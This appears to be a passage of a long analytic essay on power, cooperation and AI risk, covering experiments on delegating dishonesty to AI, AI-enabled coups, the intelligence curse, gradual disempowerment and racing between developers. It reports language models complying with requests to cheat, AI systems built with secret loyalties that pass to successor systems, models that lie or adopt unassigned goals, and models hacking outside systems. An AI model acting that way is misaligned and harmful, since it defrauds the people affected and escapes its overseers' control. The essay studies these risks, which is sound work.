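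Most of the experiments test whether power changes people. David Kipnis (1972) asked students to supervise workers they could not see and whose output he had fixed in advance. Some students could change the workers' pay or dismiss them, while others could only try to persuade them. The students with more power tried to influence the workers more often, thought less of their work and took more of the credit for it. The study was small, and the students may have acted as they thought a manager should.

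Later researchers often made people feel powerful without giving them any power. Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) had participants write about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them, and then draw the letter E on their own foreheads. Of those who recalled having power, 33% drew an E that looked right to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the others. The researchers concluded that power makes people worse at taking another person's point of view. But about 20 laboratories repeated one of the paper's experiments for the Many Labs 3 project (2016) and found no effect.

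Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) made some participants leaders, who decided how much real money they and their followers would earn. Some options paid the leader more but left the group as a whole with less. Leaders chose these options more often when they had more followers and more options to choose from. In a second experiment, with 240 people, leaders who had scored as honest beforehand treated their followers better at first, but over time power led them to treat their followers worse too. This is better evidence that power changes people, though it comes from one team and the leaders held power only for the length of an experiment.

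Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found support for the idea that power brings out the character people already have. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people who cared a great deal about being moral acted less selfishly when they felt powerful, and people who cared little acted more selfishly. Serena Chen and colleagues (2001) found a similar pattern when they seated some students in a professor's chair. Students who generally looked after others took on more of a shared task when they sat there, and the others took on less. Both experiments relied on feelings of power or on subtle cues, and experiments with such cues have often failed to replicate.

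Whether unscrupulous people seek power seems to depend on what they can get from it. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) paid students in Bangalore according to the die rolls they reported. Those who reported suspiciously high numbers were more likely to want a government job. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test in Denmark, where corruption is rare, and found that the more honest students wanted to work for the state. Unscrupulous people who seek power also don't necessarily get it. Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2020) measured students' personalities and contacted them again about 14 years later. Selfish and manipulative people had not gained more power at work than others, because their bad relationships with colleagues offset the advantage they got from being aggressive.

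Diplomats in New York provide a clear test outside the laboratory, because until late 2002 they could ignore parking fines without consequences. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) counted about 150,000 unpaid tickets over five years. Diplomats from Kuwait had nearly 250 each, while those from Norway, Sweden, Japan and several other countries had none. On average, diplomats from more corrupt countries had more unpaid tickets. When the city gained the right to take away their number plates, violations fell by almost 98%.

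Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) found a similar effect of accountability among Brazilian mayors, who can serve only two terms in a row. In audits of towns the government had picked by lottery, mayors who could still stand for re-election misappropriated 27% less money than those who could not.

Premise 4 is therefore too sweeping, since some people restrain themselves even when nobody can punish them. But many others behave well only because of outside checks, so the danger from AI depends largely on whether it weakens them.

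### Letting a machine do the cheating

One check is a person's reluctance to do something she knows is wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people are less reluctant when a machine does it for them in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). They showed 597 Americans ten die rolls on a screen and paid them one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, and one who reported a six every time earned 60.

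Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple computer program, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it. The table gives the share of participants who were honest, meaning they reported the true numbers or told the program to do so.

| Who reports | What the participant does | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enters each number | 95% |
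| A program that follows rules | States which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program that learns from examples | Picks one of three sets of past reports: honest, partly inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Sets a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how wrong it feels to cheat. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6" has to face the fact that she is lying, but she can avoid this if she only has to turn a dial towards profit and leave the program to work out how.

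The 15% figure does not show that the other 85% of people are willing to cheat knowingly. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a participant who set it at random would have chosen that position about 14% of the time. Some people may also have chosen the middle because it looked like a reasonable compromise, without thinking of it as cheating. But a manager who tells an AI system to balance accuracy and profit may not think of that as cheating either, and her customers lose just as much as they would if she did.

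Köbis and colleagues mention a case from outside the laboratory, a pricing algorithm for rented homes that they say engaged in unlawful price fixing. Its makers advertised it as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". A landlord who used such a program would never have had to ask a competitor to fix prices, which is one way an accountability gap can arise.

Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language, so the researchers also had 390 people write instructions for a human assistant and for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked the language model to cheat no more often than they asked the human. When the instructions called for full cheating, most human assistants did not carry them out, although this cost them money. Three of the four language models complied 98% of the time, and the fourth, Llama 3.3, complied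 79% of the time.

In another experiment, participants earned money and then declared it for tax, knowing that 35% of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. Models complied with requests to cheat less often than they had with the die rolls, but still much more often than people did. Here participants did ask machines to cheat slightly more than they asked humans to. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%.

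Developers can train or instruct models to refuse. In the die-roll experiment, a general reminder about fairness had little effect on three of the four models. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best, but a company cannot write a separate ban for every kind of fraud. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so results may be quite different for current models.

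Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a game in which a group loses money unless its members together contribute enough. Groups succeeded more often when each player chose a program in advance to play for them, perhaps because players then couldn't back out of a good intention halfway through. Delegating to an AI system can commit people to bad intentions in the same way.

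### Rulers who no longer need people to obey

Rulers have so far needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Enough members got inside to vote the decree down, 190 to none, and it ended about six hours after he declared it. The commander of the special forces later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag the members out.

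A coup is more likely to succeed if it depends on fewer people who might refuse to take part. Suppose that it succeeds only if ten commanders all obey, and that each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11% (0.8^10). Replacing eight of them with AI systems that never refuse raises the chance to 64%, even though the two remaining commanders are no more likely to obey than before. Real commanders watch each other and tend to join whichever side seems to be winning, so the true figures would differ, but replacing people who might refuse would still help the plotters.

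Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They identify three ways in which advanced AI could make a coup easier:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey him, even when his orders are illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI company could make a system that appears to serve everybody but secretly serves him. If that system helps to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on, and armies might adopt the systems without knowing.
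- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

None of these dangers requires many wicked people. Davidson and colleagues want companies and governments to make AI systems refuse to help with coups, have outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the most capable ones.

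The danger of exclusive access depends on how large a lead one group can gain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Its supporters expect AI to speed up AI research, so that even a small lead keeps growing. Others expect AI to replace many workers without allowing anyone to overpower the rest of the world. If they are right, a plotter's opponents would have good AI too.

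There are other reasons to doubt that a coup of this kind is near. An army would first have to hand over much of its fighting to machines, which takes years and is hard to hide, so legislators would have time to set conditions. The plotters would also have to trust their AI systems completely, because a system that could take over a country for them might also be able to keep power for itself.

AI systems could even be better than soldiers at refusing illegal orders. A soldier may obey out of fear, or because he believes in the cause, as Milgram's participants seem to have done. An AI system that reliably refused illegal orders would not obey them for either reason. But somebody has to decide which orders count as illegal and make sure nobody later removes the restriction, so the outcome would depend on who controls the system's training.

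### The intelligence curse

A government may have little reason to look after people it no longer needs, even if nobody plans a coup. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse" in a 2025 essay series. They argue that states and companies invest in people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power. A government builds schools partly because educated citizens pay more tax, and a software company offers free meals because a rival might otherwise hire its programmers. If AI does the work more cheaply, schools and free meals stop paying for themselves.

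The name comes from the "resource curse", the theory that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to be less democratic and to grow more slowly. The economist Hossein Mahdavy observed in 1970 that a state that relies on oil money can expand and cover its costs without taxing its citizens, so it can also buy off or coerce those who object. Later scholars reversed the old American slogan to "no representation without taxation".

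In 2022, governments in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, got an average of 11.5% of their revenue from taxes on companies. Drago and Laine expect that share to rise as AI companies earn more and employees less, until these governments resemble Saudi Arabia's, which gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. They think AI could be worse than oil because it doesn't run out and because oil states still need people as officials, soldiers and engineers. They also doubt that jobs in which people prefer a human, such as teaching, will protect workers, because even if parents want human teachers, someone has to pay for the school.

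Norway is a counterexample. It earns about 30% of its state revenue from oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a national fund, and is among the most democratic countries in the world. Drago and Laine reply that Norway was a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy long before it found oil, and that few countries can copy this. But most of the countries that lead in AI, apart from China, also had elections and working courts before AI arrived, so Norway may be a better guide for them than Saudi Arabia. Brückner, Bou Habib and Lokanc also found that state ownership helps link natural resources to development, particularly in countries with good policies and institutions.

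Even with its oil, Norway still needed its people to work, pay tax and serve in the army, and they could have refused. If AI took over most of that, Norwegians would have little left to bargain with except the vote. The vote may give them more power than Drago and Laine's argument suggests. Pensioners bring in little money and could hardly overthrow a government, yet rich democracies spend more on them than on almost any other group because they vote in large numbers.

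Dictatorships also differ widely from one another in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single ruler had held power in each since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers such as Oman's shared the wealth because they faced a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but expect AI to remove the threat, since a government with AI surveillance and armed drones could detect and crush nearly any uprising.

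The resource curse is disputed. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that oil's harm to democracy is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Elsewhere the record is mixed. Oil producers in Latin America have become democratic since the early 1980s, and Mexico and Indonesia, long-standing dictatorships with oil, democratised at the end of the twentieth century. Even the evidence from the small Gulf states may be misleading, because researchers can only study the states that survived. After correcting for this, Smith and Waldner no longer find evidence for a political resource curse, and they think oil may have helped some new democracies last.

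The sociologist Theda Skocpol noted that the Shah of Iran lived on oil revenue and had no alliance with any independent social class. As a result, no class had a stake in keeping him in power when the revolution came in 1979. This counts against the intelligence curse argument, which implies that a ruler who needs nobody should be secure.

The intelligence curse is a plausible theory about incentives, but it has less historical support than its name suggests. These findings can't refute it, because every oil state so far has needed its people. The cases suggest that institutions strongly affect the outcome, and that the best time to strengthen them is before the money arrives.

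### Losing control without a villain

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes a danger that doesn't depend on a greedy elite. It starts from the claim that institutions have served people partly because people ran them. A bank needs clerks and a newspaper needs writers, and they bring some ordinary human judgement to the job. That judgement fades as AI takes over the jobs, and nobody has to repeal a law for this to happen, because no law requires human judgement there.

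Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues add in *Position*, the conference version of their paper, that culture is part of the loop between wealth and political influence, because what people read affects how they vote and spend. Suppose a media company replaces its reporters with AI because readers like the result, and a ministry then uses AI to sort complaints because there are too many to read. Both decisions are sensible, but fewer people now know what is going wrong, and those who complain reach nobody who could act on it.

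Those who keep people in charge lose out to competitors who don't, so self-restraint by the powerful would not be enough to prevent a dangerous transition of power to AI. Having better people at the top would change little unless they could also agree on common rules.

Jedlička objects that such scenarios treat technology as if it advanced by itself. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that somebody has to decide to build and somebody else has to decide to walk through. People can also go back. Jedlička points out that one model of AI's rise towards superhuman ability explicitly assumes "no external disruptions" other than limited resources, which rules out strikes, bans and elections. The restrictions on data centres in New York and Amsterdam are small examples of such disruptions.

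His objection is strong where a change is visible and people dislike it, but weaker where each step is convenient. Residents noticed a data centre next door, whereas few people will campaign against a ministry for using AI to answer letters faster. Opposition may come only once the change harms people. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people will by then have lost some of the means to reverse it.

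### Malevolent leaders

The argument so far has assumed leaders with ordinary motives. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) is about leaders who enjoy cruelty or feel no guilt. It uses four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Most people have a little of some of these traits, but the paper is about people who have a great deal, such as Stalin, who gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, or Hitler, who had the executions of the 1944 plotters filmed.

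They suggest that such people may be over-represented among leaders, because people with these traits often crave power and the traits may help them get it. But Karen Landay and colleagues (2019) pooled 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were only slightly more likely to become leaders, and were slightly less effective as leaders.

Althaus and Baumann acknowledge other weaknesses in their case. Political instability or extreme ideology may explain the great atrocities better than any leader's personality. Historians may also look harder for cruelty in a ruler who killed millions than in one who did not. Althaus and Baumann reply that some autocrats, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos of Spain, used their power fairly well, so the person in charge must matter to some extent.

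Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) tested this by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such a death has little to do with the state of the country. Economic growth often changed noticeably after an autocrat died, for better or worse, but not after the death of a democratic leader. The result fits the idea that a leader's character matters most where nobody can overrule him, although the study measured growth rather than cruelty.

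AI could make a dictator's cruelty matter more by replacing the guards and officials who might disobey him. He would still die eventually, but Althaus and Baumann fear that advanced technology could remove that limit too, for example by letting him copy his mind into a computer. This is very speculative. A more modest possibility is that he could leave behind AI systems that kept enforcing his rules after his death.

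The natural remedy would be to screen candidates for high office, but most existing tests are interviews and questionnaires, which a clever liar can pass. Researchers have also studied psychopaths mainly in prison, so they know least about those who control their impulses and never get caught. Althaus and Baumann therefore want tests that people cannot cheat, perhaps using the judgement of former colleagues. Any such test would give power to whoever ran it, and a government could use it to disqualify its opponents.

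### Why average decency is not enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if people could do great harm without first rising to power, as a dictator must. He gives the example of home biology tools that would let anybody with basic training kill millions. In an essay for Aeon, he and Matthew van der Merwe call this kind of technology "easy nukes". They argue that people are so varied that some fraction, the "apocalyptic residual", will always choose any given act, however destructive.

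Until now, attempts at mass murder with advanced weapons have usually needed a team. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and a great deal of money when it released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, yet it killed fewer than 20 people. Grey and Segerie warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that one motivated person with AI might do what once took teams of experts and large resources. That person would not need accomplices, who might lose their nerve or call the police.

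Suppose that *N* people are able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a probability *p* of choosing to do so in a given year. If they decide independently and every attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

The table shows the result for different numbers of people and different levels of decency.

| People able to do it | 1 in a million would | 1 in 2 million would | 1 in 10 million would |
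|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 100 million | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Practically everyone is decent in every column of the table, which is far better behaviour than even Gawdat expects of the people he knows. Making people twice as honest halves the losses from shoplifting, but making them ten times as decent changes almost nothing when 100 million people could use a weapon, because one attacker is enough. Studies of lost wallets or of neighbours in a flood measure what most people do, so even the best results cannot answer Bostrom's argument.

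The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had yet to see data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or hacking. He also thinks that people make bad policy when they plan around extreme and unlikely cases. Bostrom claims only that nobody can be confident that such a technology doesn't exist. The calculation assumes that nobody stops an attack, although AI may help those who make vaccines or repair software as much as it helps the attacker.

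If the danger is real, guarding against it could make the other dangers of power worse. Bostrom thinks a world with easily made weapons of mass destruction might need extremely effective policing to survive. To find one would-be killer among a million people, a government would have to watch all of them closely. The worst kind of leader Althaus and Baumann describe would want to use that surveillance system after coming to power.

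A less drastic remedy is to reduce the number of people capable of an attack. In the table, when a million people are capable and one in a million would attack, the yearly risk is 63%. Halving the share who would attack lowers it to 39%, while reducing the number of capable people to 10,000 lowers it to 1%. Controls on a few dangerous materials, or on AI models that provide instructions for using them, could achieve that reduction without monitoring the whole population. But they would also leave those 10,000 people, and whoever chooses them, with more power over everyone else.

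## What human cooperation rests on, and when it fails

In its strongest form, the cooperation argument starts from the fact that billions of strangers already rely on each other, although many of them are lazy, greedy or frightened. Someone in Lisbon eats rice that a farmer in Vietnam grew, and neither has to be a good person for this to happen. People have spent thousands of years developing habits, rules and institutions that make cooperation worthwhile and cheating risky. If they can adapt these to a transition of power to AI in time, bad motives need not lead to disaster. This version even offers a reply to premise 4, because it relies on other people to restrain the powerful.

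### Why people cooperate with strangers

People often help because they expect help in return. Suppose that a favour costs the giver *c* and is worth *b* to the person who receives it. The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak (2006) showed that helping those who help back can pay only if

*w* > *c*/*b*,

where *w* is the chance that the two will meet again. If the favour costs 2 and is worth 6, that chance has to be above one in three. Reputation extends the same logic to people who will never meet again. In that case, *w* becomes the chance that others know how someone behaved in the past. An online seller who could keep a stranger's money usually posts the parcel, because buyers leave reviews.

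Neither reason explains why people leave tips in towns they will never revisit. In *A Cooperative Species* (2011), the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis argue that many people are "strong reciprocators", who cooperate if others do and punish cheats even when it costs them money and brings them nothing. Sceptics reply that people evolved in small communities where somebody nearly always found out about cheating, so they may be slow to believe that nobody is watching.

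The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks human cooperation began because early humans could find enough food only by working together, so each had a reason to care whether their partners survived and whether others wanted them as a partner. In an experiment he published with Katharina Hamann and other colleagues in 2011, three-year-olds who had pulled on ropes together to get toys usually evened out the split when one child got more. They shared less when they had not worked together. Chimpanzees shared about equally little whether or not they had worked together.

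The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives more weight to culture. Children copy the norms around them, and groups with norms that help them cooperate tend to grow and attract imitators. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich et al., 2006) reports experiments in 15 populations, from foragers to city dwellers. In every population, some people gave up money to punish an unequal division, but the proportion who did so varied greatly. People shared more in the populations that punished more. In a later study, Henrich's team found that people who bought more of their food in markets treated strangers more fairly. Trade may teach people to be fair, or fair-minded communities may find it easier to trade.

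Institutions spare individuals from having to punish anyone themselves. A landlord can let a flat to a stranger because a court will enforce the lease.

### The public-goods game

The public-goods game shows how much cooperation depends on such arrangements. Four players receive 20 units each and decide at the same time how many to put into a common project. Every unit in the project pays 0.4 units to each of the four players, whoever contributed it. A player therefore ends with

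20 − own contribution + 0.4 × everyone's contributions.

If all four give everything, the project holds 80 units and each player ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one keeps his 20 units while the others give theirs, the project holds 60, so he ends with 20 + 24 = 44 and the others with 24 each. If nobody gives anything, they all stay at 20. Whatever the others do, a player loses 0.6 units for each unit he contributes, while the other three gain 1.2 between them.

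In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had 112 students in Zurich play this game for real money. Each student played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the punishment rounds, players saw what the others had contributed and could then pay to reduce another player's earnings. Taking away a tenth of someone's earnings cost one unit, and taking away everything cost 30. Some groups stayed together, while others got new members every round, so a player who punished a free-rider would probably never benefit if that person began contributing more.

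The table gives the average contributions, out of 20, from Fehr and Gächter's 1999 working paper of the same title.

| Group | No punishment: all rounds | No punishment: last round | Punishment: all rounds | Punishment: last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New members each round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In one of the fixed groups, all four players gave nothing in the last round without punishment and everything in the last round with it. Their characters can hardly have changed in a two-hour session. Fehr and Gächter suggest that some players are purely selfish, while many are willing to give as long as others do. Without punishment, players can protest against a free-rider only by giving nothing themselves, which also hurts everyone else, and cooperation collapses. The threat of punishment makes the selfish players give, which lets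 the others keep giving too.

But punishment is expensive. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton (2008) found that in ten-round games, groups that could punish earned no more than groups that could not. They earned more only when the game lasted 50 rounds, because by then the threat of punishment was usually enough to maintain cooperation.

### When people punish the generous

These results came from Switzerland. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, repeated the experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities, keeping each group together for ten rounds. Each unit a player spent on punishment now took three from the person punished. In every city, some players punished people who had given at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues call "antisocial punishment". It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in Muscat and Athens some of the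 most generous players fared about as badly as the free-riders.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

When nobody could punish, Melbourne's students contributed the least, and Muscat's contributed twice as much. The cities differed in more than their students' generosity, because letting players punish each other increased contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

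Revenge explains part of this. Free-riders correctly guess that the biggest contributors punished them, and they retaliate in the next round. Some people may also resent anyone who makes them look mean. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where more people excuse tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law is weaker. But the sample contains only 16 groups of students, and such countries differ in many other ways. Gintis suggested that democracy explained the pattern, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points to China as an exception, since students in Chengdu rarely punished the generous.

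This result weakens the idea that neighbours and customers can keep order if official institutions fail. People seem to accept a penalty from other players more readily where they trust courts and the police. If a transition to AI damaged that trust, informal pressure might turn into feuds when people most needed it to keep order.

### Fishing grounds and the ozone layer

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder gains from adding one more animal while all of them share the damage from overgrazing. He saw private ownership or state control as the main remedies. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, collected cases in which neither was necessary. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared alpine pasture than he could feed through the winter. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey,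 drew lots for fishing spots and moved one spot along each day. Everybody got a turn at the best spots, and anyone who found a neighbour in his place would object at once.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tended to meet:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
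- Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
- Monitors watch the resource and the users, and answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and increase for repeat offenders.
- People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government accepts the users' right to organise.
- Large systems consist of smaller ones, each with its own rules.

Michael Cox and colleagues (2010) reviewed 91 studies and found that the evidence largely supported the list. But most of the cases involve a few hundred or a few thousand people who know each other and expect their children to live in the same place.

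States have managed something similar at least once. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited production of CFCs. Every country has since joined, and the world has stopped making about 99% of the chemicals the treaty covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

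The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, gave countries reasons beyond goodwill to cooperate. It restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would have lost customers and suppliers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and money from a common fund. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell substitutes. Scientists were also able to detect cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries were declaring almost no production. Another team traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back.

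AI development meets few of the conditions that helped in these cases.

| What helped | Does AI development have it? |
|---|---|
| Few participants, whom everyone can identify | Partly. Few companies can train the most capable models, but anyone can copy a model once its developer publishes it |
| Others can see who breaks the rules | Partly. Large data centres are hard to hide, but the work inside them is not |
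| Those affected help to make the rules | Hardly. Most people can only vote for politicians who might regulate the companies |
| Penalties that increase step by step | Not between rival companies or states |
| An affordable substitute | No |
| Staying outside costs more than joining | No |

The last condition might be the easiest to create, because only a handful of companies make the chips that advanced AI requires. States that control the supply could offer chips to every country that accepts inspections and refuse them to the rest, much as the Montreal Protocol did with trade. The United States has instead used chip limits mainly to stay ahead of China, and a country that expects to be cut off whatever it does has no reason to accept inspections.

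The biggest difference between the AI race and ozone depletion is that supporters of the dominance doctrine expect the race's winner to dominate everyone else, whereas no government thought destroying ozone would give it that power. Reciprocity fails among rivals who expect such a victory, because someone who expects to win permanently does not expect to need a rival's help again.

### The paradox of trust

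In *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, a talk he gave in Beijing in March 2025, Harari describes asking people who lead AI development two questions. He first asks why they are moving so fast despite the risks. Almost all answer that they would like to be more careful, but their competitors would not slow down and the most ruthless people would win. He then asks whether they could trust the superintelligent AI they are building, and the same people say they could.

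Harari finds this absurd. People have thousands of years of experience with human ambition and ways to check it, but almost none with AI systems, which can already lie and adopt goals that nobody gave them. He compares the developers to people who learn that alien spaceships will land in 2030 and simply hope that the aliens are friendly. He therefore wants people to trust each other more before they build superintelligent AI.

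Developers might reasonably trust their own AI systems more than their rivals, because a company can train, test and retrain its own system but cannot do this to a rival. We also have only Harari's summary of these private conversations, and people who doubt that they can control AI may be less likely to lead an AI company. His point is stronger, though, when developers race because they distrust each other, since racing leaves them less time to test their systems and so makes their trust in AI less justified.

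His remedy is vague because he does not explain how rivals with good reasons for distrust should begin to trust each other. A simple model suggests they may not need to.

### How decent developers can end up racing

Suppose developers A and B each choose between being careful and racing. In the table, the first number is how good A thinks the outcome is, and the second is how good B thinks it is.

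| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither developer wants to exploit the other. Each would rather be careful (4) than win the race (3) if the other is careful too. But each thinks it would be terrible to be careful while the other races ahead (0).

Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will be careful. Being careful is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Being careful is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. If A puts the chance at 60%, racing is worth 2.6 and being careful 2.4, so A races. B thinks the same way and races too. Each gets 2 when both could have had 4, and each can point to the other's racing as proof that its suspicions were right.

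Now suppose that inspectors would discover a secret race with probability *v*, early enough for the other developer to join in, so that both end with 2. Being careful is then worth 4*p* + 2*v*(1 − *p*), because a careful developer is less likely to fall behind. Racing is worth (3 − *v*)*p* + 2(1 − *p*), because a racer is less likely to get away with it. Being careful is better if

*p* > 2(1 − *v*) / (3 − *v*).

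With no inspections, A again needs two-thirds confidence in B. This falls to 40% if inspectors would catch half of all secret races, and to about 18% if they would catch 80%. Verification therefore replaces most of the trust that Harari asks for.

Inspections can also restrain people who are not decent. Suppose a ruthless developer would enjoy winning alone and values it at 5. Without inspections, he races whatever he expects his rival to do. With them, racing against a careful rival is worth 5 − 3*v* to him, which is less than the 4 he gets from being careful too when *v* is above one-third. This is the best answer to premise 4 within the cooperation argument, as long as the other side would notice in time and could still respond.

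These numbers are invented, and reality is harder in at least two ways. First, a careful developer needs every rival to be careful too. If five rivals are each independently 90% likely to be careful, the chance that all of them are is only 59%. Second, if a lead of a few months is decisive, even a good inspector may raise the alarm too late.

Inspectors should report whether a rival is keeping to the agreed precautions, but reveal as little as possible about how good its models are. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams, the hostility between them, and how much they know about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to skip precautions.

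The Cold War shows that enemies can agree to such checks. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and to let each other's inspectors watch. They destroyed almost 2,700. The treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile. Inspectors can count missiles, but counting chips would not show whether they were being used to train a dangerous model or to predict the weather.

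### What rivals had agreed by December 2026

The leading companies said publicly that they wanted to escape the race. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development on 12 September 2026, within nine hours of each other. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning of the danger to humanity.

Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes a plan that Amodei had set out in an essay. He wants outside evaluators to have offices, badges and laptops inside each company, and said that Anthropic would admit them regardless of what its rivals did. Altman promised that OpenAI would follow. Amodei thinks the easiest agreement for states to reach would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed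 limit on AI systems that improve themselves harder still. DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility* adds that he considers a general slowdown or pause the hardest of all. He compares the speed limit to treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* is sceptical that AI companies will slow down, because commercial rivals rarely hold back. At Asilomar in 1975, geneticists agreed on safety rules for experiments with DNA, but their rivalry was scientific, not commercial. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result.

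On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. The voluntary accord calls for each company to have internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a team to run them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The same day, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems.

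CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since set deadlines for the accord. On 3 December they agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have board committees review compliance by then.

These are real steps, but they do little to end a race. The accord sets no limit on speed. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. A rival deciding whether to hold back needs to see those reports too. Amodei's resident evaluators would come closer to the inspectors in the model if they could tell outsiders what they found.

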